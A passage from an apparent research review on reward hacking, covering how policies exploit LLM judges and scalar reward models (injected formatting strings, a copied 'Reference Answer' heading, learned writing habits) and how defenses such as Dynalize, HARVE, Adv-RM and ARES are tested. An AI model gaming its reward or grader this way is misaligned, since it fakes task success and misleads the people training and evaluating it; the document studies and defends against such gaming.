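Of the two main sets of ten, training on the strongest strings raised the rate from 30.4% with no hardening to 98.2%, while training on the varied strings reduced it to 4.0%. Training on 50 strings left the rate at 99.9%. Li and colleagues attribute this failure to imbalance, because 41 of the 50 strings came from just two classes. But those two classes make up a slightly larger share of the full set, 230 of 265 strings, and the simple recipe on that set left the rate at 32%, so imbalance alone can't explain the failure at 50 strings.

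The counting method may explain part of the increase. A question counts as a failure if any of the 572 held-out strings works, so one string that the hardened judge accepts for every question is enough to raise the rate from 30% to nearly 100%. The published averages don't show how many strings were responsible. Li and colleagues also trained each version in this comparison only once, so a second run at 50 strings might give a very different result. They repeated the comparison on Qwen2.5-RLVR and found rates of 0.5% to 1.0% for all four sizes, but the strings had barely fooled that judge in the first place.

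The training exploits also have to vary in the right way. The researchers replaced their nine classes with two automatic groupings, one based on which questions each string flipped and the other on text similarity. Balancing the training over these groups left false positive rates of 97% and nearly 100%. The text-based grouping separated German from English and Markdown from program code, and scattered the chat-formatting strings across several groups. A person had created the nine classes by reading about 100 strings and looking for recurring patterns. Two language models, given only short descriptions of the classes, sorted the strings almost identically.

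### Retraining a preference model on what a policy exploited

The defenses above protect yes/no judges against exploits that are short strings. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas et al., 2026) tested hardening a scalar reward model against exploits that are writing habits. The policy played a counselor, and the reward model was trained on about 30,000 preference pairs based on annotations by clinical psychologists. The gold score came from MindEval, a benchmark in which a language model grades simulated counseling conversations from 1 to 6.

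During an earlier training run, a language model had listed 20 habits that the reward model seemed to favor, such as asking several questions at once, explaining the science behind an exercise, or repeating the patient's words at length. Baldo and colleagues used this list to build about 15,000 new preference pairs. The chosen response in each pair showed none of the 20 habits and scored in the top quarter on the original reward model. The rejected response answered the same prompt and showed at least one of them. The researchers then trained a new reward model on both the old and new pairs.

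The retrained model was about as accurate as the old one on ordinary test pairs, at 78.6% against 78.5%. But when a policy trained on its scores, the reward kept rising while the MindEval score first improved and then fell, as before. The retrained model failed the most demanding of the four tests, in which the policy itself searches for exploits. Baldo and colleagues don't report how well it ranked new examples of the 20 habits, so it is unclear whether the repair failed even on familiar types.

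They describe the habits found in the second run as mostly different from those in the first. Some clearly are, such as ending a conversation with a single word ("Night.") or asking how an exercise felt before the patient has tried it. However, at least six of the 15 descriptions closely match old ones, including asking several questions at once, repeating the patient's words, and asking questions with a menu of answers. Retraining may have made these habits less common, but it didn't eliminate them.

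The one-word farewells may be a side effect of the repair. Many of the original 20 habits made replies longer, so the new pairs probably favored short replies. Fein and colleagues found that several newer reward models also overcorrect for length.

Each chosen response had to score highly on the original reward model, so some may have contained exploits that nobody had listed yet. The new training would then have reinforced those exploits. Selecting the chosen responses by human judgment would avoid this problem but cost more.

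### Penalties that change during training

Baldo and colleagues propose leaving the reward model as it is and correcting its scores while the policy trains. Their method, Dynalize, uses the reward

$$r_t(x,y) = r_{RM}(x,y) - \lambda \sum_{j \in B_t} h_j(x,y)$$

Here $B_t$ is the list of penalties active at training step $t$, and $h_j$ is 1 if the response shows habit $j$ and 0 otherwise. The weight $\lambda$ is 0.5. A reply that scores 1.6 and shows three listed habits gets a reward of 0.1. A plainer reply that scores 1.2 and shows none of them still gets 1.2, so its reward is now higher.

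Every five steps, a large language model reads 32 recent responses with their scores and looks for flaws in the ones that training is reinforcing. It can add one penalty at a time to a list, and a second check rejects duplicates. A smaller model judges every response against the whole list. A penalty leaves the list once no response in a batch triggers it.

With the original reward model alone, the policy's score on MindEval, a counseling benchmark, peaked at 3.69 and fell to 3.37 by step 200. With the penalties, it peaked at 3.92 and ended at 3.80. In a separate experiment on short stories, final scores on a 100-point benchmark were 54.8 without penalties and 60.5 with them. The same language model wrote the penalties and graded MindEval, which could have biased the comparison, but two other graders found gaps at least as large.

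Dynalize can only penalize a habit after the policy has started to show it. Under the reward model alone, the share of counseling replies beginning with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60%. With Dynalize, the share grew in the same way until a penalty covered the habit. The method also adds the work of judging every response, and the judge could have exploits too. For example, a policy might learn to keep a habit in a form that the judge doesn't recognize.

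### Editing the final layer

HARVE, a method Liu and colleagues published with RewardHackBench, repairs a scalar reward model without training it. Such a model computes its score as $w^\top h$, where $h$ represents the prompt and response, and HARVE changes only $w$.

For each reward model, the researchers chose the three or four legal and policy patterns on which it did worst. They took the training pairs in which the flawed response outscored the good one and averaged the difference in $h$ between the two responses. This gives one direction per pattern. HARVE then reduces the part of $w$ that lies along these directions:

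$$w_{new} = w - \alpha P w$$

The matrix $P$ projects a vector onto the space that the directions span, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the edit. Suppose the weights are $w = (3, 4)$ and the first coordinate measures false authority. A good response at $(1, 2)$ scores 11 and a flawed one at $(3, 1)$ scores 13. At $\alpha = 1$, the weights become $(0, 4)$ and the scores become 8 and 4. When $\alpha$ is above 1, the first weight is negative, so the model penalizes false authority. The researchers chose values of $\alpha$ from 1.10 to 2.50, depending on the model.

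The table shows how often the eight reward models from the published results ranked the good response higher on test pairs, on average. Fine-tuning used five general preference pairs for every pair from RewardHackBench.

| Version | Patterns used for the edit | Other patterns |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 62.3% | 79.9% |
| Fine-tuned | 69.6% | 82.1% |
| HARVE | 86.2% | 80.9% |

HARVE gained about 24 points (21.1 according to the paper's text) on new examples of the patterns it was built to remove, and 1 point on other patterns. On those other patterns, it improved five reward models and slightly weakened three, although the paper's text reports an improvement for all eight. Fine-tuning did slightly better on the other patterns, but its training data appear to have included some of them, so this isn't a fair comparison of how the two methods handle new types.

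The researchers used none of the patterns from the older LLMBar benchmark for the edit, so those patterns offer a cleaner test. Accuracy on answers to the wrong prompt rose by an average of 5.7 points, mostly because two reward models improved a lot. Accuracy on polished but flawed answers fell by 1.1 points. On RM-Bench, a benchmark with subtle errors in chat, code, mathematics and safety questions, accuracy rose by about 5 points on average. About half of that average came from RM-Mistral. The researchers had considered RM-Bench when choosing $\alpha$.

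Liu and colleagues also looked for a common cause behind the patterns. They estimated a general style direction, which reflects polish and elaboration, and found that it overlapped moderately with the directions for individual patterns (an average cosine of 0.40). Removing only the style direction lowered accuracy by 0.8 points on the targeted patterns and raised it by 0.1 points on the others. Apparently, no single style preference could be removed to fix several patterns at once.

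The researchers didn't train a policy on HARVE's edited scores, so their results don't show whether a new search would find exploits. *BIASREDUCER* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026), a later method with the same lead researcher, prepares edits for several attributes, such as length and confidence, and selects among them for each new dataset. It raised average accuracy on three benchmarks by 7 to 18 points and made policies less wordy and less sycophantic, but someone still has to name the attributes in advance.

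### Breadth and the number of examples

The linear example from the section on transfer suggests why the variety of exploits in training should matter more than the number of examples. If a reward model's errors lie along several directions, training on one type of exploit corrects the error along one direction. More examples of that type make the correction more precise, but an exploit that uses a perpendicular direction still raises the reward by as much as before. A single example of another type can add a direction that the training would otherwise miss. HARVE works almost exactly this way, and its results match the prediction, with a large improvement on the patterns it removes and little change elsewhere.

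The best experimental evidence comes from Omni-Judge. Li and colleagues kept the number of training examples fixed and changed only the mix of strings, and balancing the same 265 strings improved protection considerably. The other studies support the same conclusion but are less controlled. For example, training on 20,000 truncated answers, all of one type, barely changed Master-RM's resistance to a large and varied pool.

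This evidence is limited because it comes mainly from one judge. The unexplained failure at 50 strings also shows that covering every class doesn't guarantee protection. Breadth made no difference on Qwen3-30B, where a single repair seems to have fixed one general weakness. The 20 habits listed by Baldo and colleagues also look fairly broad, but a policy still found a way around them. The list covered only what one policy had discovered in one run.

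A direct test would harden a judge on eight of the nine classes, measure its false positive rate on the ninth, and repeat this with each class held out in turn, using several random seeds. Each training run takes 24 minutes for Omni-Judge, so nine classes with five seeds each would take about 18 hours on one processor.

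## Attacking a defended reward model again

After hardening a reward model, a developer can search it for exploits again. If the search finds any, the defense is incomplete. If it finds none, either few exploits remain or the hardening has disrupted the search. Tramèr and colleagues saw such a disruption in image classifiers, where training on one-step attacks led a classifier to produce misleading gradients.

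Exploits collected from other models avoid this problem, because the hardened model doesn't influence how they are made. However, they reveal only flaws that the models share. A tester who uses only one of the two methods can therefore approve a weak defense.

### Two rounds of Adv-RM

Bukharin and colleagues hardened scalar reward models with exploits that their trained attacker, Adv-RM, had found. Each new preference pair has an exploit as the rejected response and an ordinary response with an above-average score as the chosen one. The pairs need no human labels, because the attacker's filtered output is nearly always bad. They added about 1,000 pairs to the original preference data, trained a new reward model from scratch, trained a new attacker against it, and repeated the process.

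Bukharin and colleagues stopped after two rounds because the attack no longer worked. In simulation, policies did best when the reward model had trained on about 1,000 exploit pairs, and worse when it had trained on more. They suspect overfitting, since the exploits resemble one another.

With real preference data, policies trained on the hardened model's scores stayed better than their starting model for two to three times as many steps as policies trained in the ordinary way. In simulation, the policies' peak quality rose only slightly, so the main benefit was that quality declined later.

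Hardening the reward model tripled the compute used. Ordinary training takes 224 A100 hours, 32 for the reward model and 192 for the policy. Each round of hardening adds 192 hours for an attacker and 32 for a new reward model, so two rounds bring the total to 672.

The failed attack is weak evidence of robustness, because Adv-RM both produced the training exploits and tested the result. Adv-RM tends to miss flaws that its two reward models share, so those flaws could survive any number of rounds. The longer training runs are better evidence, because an ordinary policy doesn't avoid shared flaws.

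### The same defense under a different attack

Tamber and colleagues note that the Adv-RM study didn't test its hardened models against standard attacks. In their own study, they hardened a 3-billion-parameter scalar reward model in several ways and ran three searches on each version. The table shows attack success rates.

| Attacks used in hardening | Character and word edits | Gradient-guided token swaps | Word swaps proposed by a language model |
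|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.3% | 95.3% | 99.3% |
| Character and word edits | 67.0% | 88.0% | 96.0% |
| Gradient-guided token swaps | 73.7% | 68.3% | 97.0% |
| Both, plus two other methods | 62.7% | 64.7% | 97.0% |

Hardening the model with gradient-guided swaps cut the success rate of that search from 95% to 68%. A tester who repeated only that search would miss that word swaps still succeeded 97% of the time, although they needed 76 steps on average instead of 49.

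Hardening a reward model can help in training even when a dedicated attacker still succeeds 97% of the time. The researchers trained 8-billion-parameter policies on the scores of reward models hardened with all four methods. Gemini 3 Flash preferred these policies' responses in about 46% of comparisons and those of policies trained with an unhardened reward model in 39% to 43%. The policies trained with hardened reward models also tended to stay closer to their starting model.

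### Repeat searches on hardened judges

Li and colleagues ran the search again on three judges after hardening them on AdvJudge-Zero's strings. As before, the search took its candidates from each judge's own predictions, and the researchers removed any that contained the correct answer.

| Hardened judge | Strings tried | Strings accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Omni-Judge | 50 | 0 |
| Qwen3-30B | 807 | 0 |
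| Qwen2.5-RLVR | 685 | 18 |

The result for Omni-Judge is not very informative, because the search had barely worked on this judge before hardening. It had found only 35 real exploits, each working on a single question. If it tried the method's usual 690 strings on each of 50 questions, about one attempt in 1,000 succeeded. At that rate, 50 attempts on the unhardened judge would probably have found nothing either. Yet strings from Llama models had fooled the unhardened judge on 99% of questions, and new strings from other models still fooled the better of its two hardened versions on 12%.

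The zero for Qwen3-30B means more, because the original search had fooled that judge on every question. But the new strings from other models still fooled the hardened version on about 10% of questions. The two results are compatible, because the 10% figure counts a question if any of 3,954 attempts on it succeeds. If every attempt were independent and equally likely to succeed, about one in 37,000 would work, and a search with 807 attempts would almost certainly find nothing. Even a full search of 34,500 attempts would find only about one exploit on average.

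On Qwen2.5-RLVR, 15 of the 18 accepted strings copied the "Reference Answer" heading from the judge's prompt. One of them gave 31 as the answer, added the heading and repeated 31 below it, so the judge's input contained a reference that matched the answer. Li and colleagues leave these 15 out of their main figure because they consider them a separate kind of attack, which cleaning the input should stop. But a policy that learned to write the heading would receive the full reward, so the exclusion is reasonable only if the developer cleans the input.

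One of the other three strings was a correct answer with different spacing. Li and colleagues count the last two as real errors. The judge accepted $2x^2 - 2x + 2$ where the reference was $x^2 - 2x + 2$, and it accepted a lowercase "d" for option D.

This search takes its strings from the judge's predictions, which hardening also changes. The hardened judge's predictions may yield only weaker exploits, so the search would fail even if many other exploits still worked.

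### Training a policy on the hardened judge

Li and colleagues hardened the judge, Qwen3-30B, and then repeated their training runs on its verdicts. Each policy wrote 8,000 responses over 500 training steps. The researchers called a run collapsed if the judge wrongly rewarded at least 200 of those responses.

| Benchmark | Judge | Collapsed runs | Median number of wrong responses rewarded | Correct responses |
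|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Unhardened | 5 of 10 | 168 | 15.4% |
| MATH | Hardened | 0 of 10 | 40 | 19.0% |
| GSM8K | Unhardened | 3 of 10 | 86 | 6.2% |
| GSM8K | Hardened | 0 of 10 | 17 | 12.8% |

A policy can collapse suddenly. In one run with the unhardened judge, it wrote coherent mathematics until step 149, but by step 170 it wrote nothing.

Ten clean runs don't rule out further collapses. If a quarter of runs with the hardened judge collapsed, ten in a row would still be clean about 6% of the time. The count of wrong responses is also rough, because the check accepted any response that contained the reference answer, so a response that concluded "12" would pass if the reference was 2. Two of the ten MATH runs with the hardened judge also ended with very short responses, though the judge rarely rewarded wrong ones.

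Testing a reward model with a pool of strings can miss exploits, as it did with General-verifier. Strings from other models rarely fooled General-verifier, but all five policies trained on its verdicts collapsed. In each run, it wrongly rewarded about half of the 8,000 responses. Unlike Qwen3-30B, General-verifier reasons before giving a verdict. When a solution broke off without an answer, it supplied one in its own reasoning and then approved the solution, so the policy could exploit it without any special string.

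With Omni-Judge, the results of the two tests differed in the opposite direction. Strings from other models fooled the unhardened judge, but a policy trained on its verdicts did not collapse. The policy never wrote the chat-formatting strings that fool this judge, and the judge rejected the empty and wrong responses the policy did write. Li and colleagues therefore couldn't tell from these runs whether hardening helped.

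### Why a training run can miss a flaw

A policy can learn an exploit only if it sometimes writes it and the reward model accepts it. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a survey of errors in the verifiers used for training, likewise makes reachability the condition for a systematic error to be exploitable. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, turned this idea into a number that a tester can measure before training. They call it exposure, the expected number of rewarded exploits per training step:

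$$\text{exposure} = N \cdot \hat{p} \cdot \text{FPR}$$

Here $N$ is the number of responses per step, $\hat{p}$ is the share of the starting policy's responses that show a given pattern, and FPR is the share of questions on which the judge accepts that pattern. With 256 responses per step, a pattern that appears in 2% of responses and that the judge accepts on half the questions has an exposure of 2.56.

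The researchers studied a policy with 1.5 billion parameters and 14 known exploit patterns, such as a lone bracket or a claim that the answer is correct. Of 174,760 responses from the original policy, only 19 showed any of these patterns. Even a judge that accepted every one would reward only 0.03 exploits per step, or about eight in a run of 300 steps. In the runs where a pattern took hold, the policy had first collected 234 to 804 rewards for it. A run with the original policy would therefore be very unlikely to reveal the judge's flaws. No pattern took hold in three control runs with the most vulnerable judge and a policy that had seen no exploits.

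To make the flaws reachable, Lyu and colleagues fine-tuned the policy on 2,000 of its own correct answers after replacing some with exploits. They varied how often each pattern appeared, then trained the policy against seven judges. A pattern took hold in 12 of 33 runs. In all 12, the first pattern to take hold was the one with the highest exposure. It also had the highest false positive rate in only six of them, so the flaw that looks worst in a test of fixed strings is often not the first that a policy exploits.

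The choice of training problems also mattered. All 12 cases occurred on hard problems, even though the judges accepted exploits about equally often on easy ones. The training algorithm was GRPO, which TOMPA also uses. If the judge accepts a share $q$ of the eight responses to a question, an accepted one receives an advantage of

$$\sqrt{\frac{7(1-q)}{8q}}$$

On hard problems, the vulnerable judges accepted about 20% of responses early in training, which gives an accepted response an advantage of 1.9. On easy problems they accepted about 65%, which gives an advantage of 0.7. An accepted exploit has a larger advantage when most honest attempts fail, so a test that uses only easy problems could pass a vulnerable judge.

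Lyu and colleagues also simulated repairs by making a judge reject one pattern by rule and repeating the run. In two runs they blocked the pattern with the highest false positive rate, and the policy still started with the pattern it had exploited first in the original run. In two others they blocked that first-exploited pattern, and the policy exploited a different one only 10 and 20 steps later than it had exploited the original. Removing one exploit can therefore leave a training run almost as vulnerable as before.

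Exposure predicts only the first exploit. In several runs, a second pattern, which the judge accepted more often, later overtook the first, so a short run can miss it. The detectors also cover only the 14 known patterns and ignore any response with real mathematical work, so they would probably miss the unfinished solutions that fooled general-verifier in the runs by Li and colleagues.

### Loops of search and repair

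Adv-RM repairs only the reward model. *ARES* (Liang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop that searches for failures of a policy and its scalar reward model together, then repairs both. The paper is about safety, so an exploit here is a harmful response that the reward model scores highly.

The search uses a separate language model to write each request from a harmful topic, a persona, a goal and a tactic. In one request, for example, a digital forensics expert wants a realistic fake video for a courtroom demonstration. The same model also writes a harmful response and a safe one.

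The method then checks whether the policy answers the request harmfully and whether the reward model overrates harmful text. When an attempt succeeds, the ingredients behind it become more likely in later requests. Each one's weight $w$ changes to

$$w' = \min\left(w\left(1 + 0.2\,\frac{s_{judge}}{5} + 0.2\,\min\left(\frac{s_{rm}}{40}, 1\right)\right),\ 0.15\right)$$

where $s_{judge}$ is a judge's rating of the harm from 0 to 5 and $s_{rm}$ is the reward model's score. A rating of 5 and a score of 20 would raise a weight of 0.05 to 0.065. The cap at 0.15 prevents the search from settling on a single ingredient.

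The repair starts with the reward model, because its scores serve as the rewards when the policy is retrained. The reward model trains on its own failures, along with general preference data and examples that discourage needless refusals. The policy then trains on the requests it had answered harmfully.

Liang and colleagues ran one full pass on a policy with 1.7 billion parameters and a reward model with 4 billion. The pass took about 13 hours on eight A100 processors, and the search took nine of those hours. The first search exposed a failure in 63.5% of attempts, and a second search after the repair exposed one in 4.3%. The reward model's accuracy on one set of adversarial safety questions rose from 78.7% to 94.8%, but the policy's rate of needless refusals also rose, from 7% to 10%.

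The drop to 4.3% has the same weakness as Adv-RM's failed attack, because the second search used the same method as the first. The 4.3% figure also combines policy failures with reward model failures, so it doesn't show how robust the reward model is on its own. The policy's safety on HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests, rose from 75% to 95%. This evidence is more independent, but the set of requests is fixed. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that their search covers only single-turn requests built from their list of ingredients. They ran the whole process with two attacker models and got similar results. A stronger check would have used each attacker on the system repaired with the other's exploits.

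Another loop repairs rubrics, which are weighted lists of criteria that a judge applies to a response. In *Recursive Reward Improvement via Adversarial Meta-Prompt Evolution*, Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026) have a language model write a useless answer meant to score as highly as possible. They also have a language model write an honest answer without seeing the rubric. If the honest answer doesn't outscore the useless one by at least 0.20, the method revises the rubric and attacks it again with a new answer. It keeps the revision only if the new attack does less well than the last.

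The loop ends after at most two revisions, even if the attack still succeeds. In one setting, adding the attacker raised the trained policy's score on a medical benchmark by 2.7 points. The method can therefore improve a policy without producing an unexploitable rubric, but robustness reports should count a rubric as vulnerable if the attacker can still exploit it.

A loop of this kind can also make up for a weak attacker. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) does this by giving the attacker full access to the program that checks an AI agent's work. A policy in training lacks this access, but it may be more capable than the attacker or make many more attempts.

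### A combined protocol

The three kinds of test miss different flaws, so testers should run all of them before claiming that a hardened reward model is robust. The table lists what they should keep the same when comparing models.

| Test | Keep the same for every model | Flaws it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Search on the target | Search method, number of attempts, questions and random seeds | Those that the method can't propose, or that hardening has hidden from it |
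| Pool of exploits from several source models | Source models, search settings and pool size | Those that only the target has |
| Policy training | Starting policy, problems, number of steps, KL penalty and number of runs | Those that the policy rarely or never writes |

The exploits will differ between models. Testing models A and B with strings found by attacking model A would be unfair, because only model A would face an attack designed for it.

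A tester should first run every test on the unhardened model. Before Omni-Judge was hardened, the direct search and the policy training each found too few exploits for later tests to show whether hardening had helped.

The pool should come from several model families, because Omni-Judge was far more vulnerable to Llama strings than to others. None of the pool's strings should appear in the hardening data. The test should also use at least one search method that was not used in hardening, since the results of Tamber and colleagues show that repeating the same attack can make a defense look much stronger than it is.

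The best starting policy for the training run is the one the developer plans to use. Training a smaller policy takes less compute, but its failure to find an exploit is only weak evidence that a more capable policy would also fail. The training problems should include hard ones. Before training, the tester can sample a few thousand responses to estimate how often the policy produces known patterns. If a dangerous pattern almost never appears, the tester can fine-tune the policy on a few examples of it to see what would happen if a policy learned to write it.

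Quality checks during the run shouldn't rely on the reward model under test. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, the policy trains against one judge, and a panel of three judges from different model families evaluates it. Judges that applied the rubric preferred the trained policy, while judges without it preferred the original model. So the evaluators should differ in their instructions as well as their model families.

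The report should give the result of each test and the share of questions on which at least one test fooled the reward model. To include the training runs in that share, the tester can have the trained policies answer the same held-out questions.

The union grows with the number of attempts, so the report should also state the size of each search and pool and the success rate of a typical single exploit. It should also state how many training runs collapsed, because an average over runs can hide a collapse in a few of them.

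This is practical for a small judge. An AdvJudge-Zero search takes less than an hour, and the training runs by Lyu and colleagues took about five hours each on a single processor, so ten runs would take about two days. Testing a large scalar reward model takes more compute if the search trains an attacker, as Adv-RM does. A developer could run the full protocol before each major training run and use checks that need less compute in between.

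Fixed suites are useful for those quicker checks. After each change to a reward model, a developer can replay every exploit found so far and learn within minutes whether an old flaw has returned. The developer should add any new exploits after each search or training run, and should report the suite's results separately from other results because the model has already been repaired against those exploits.
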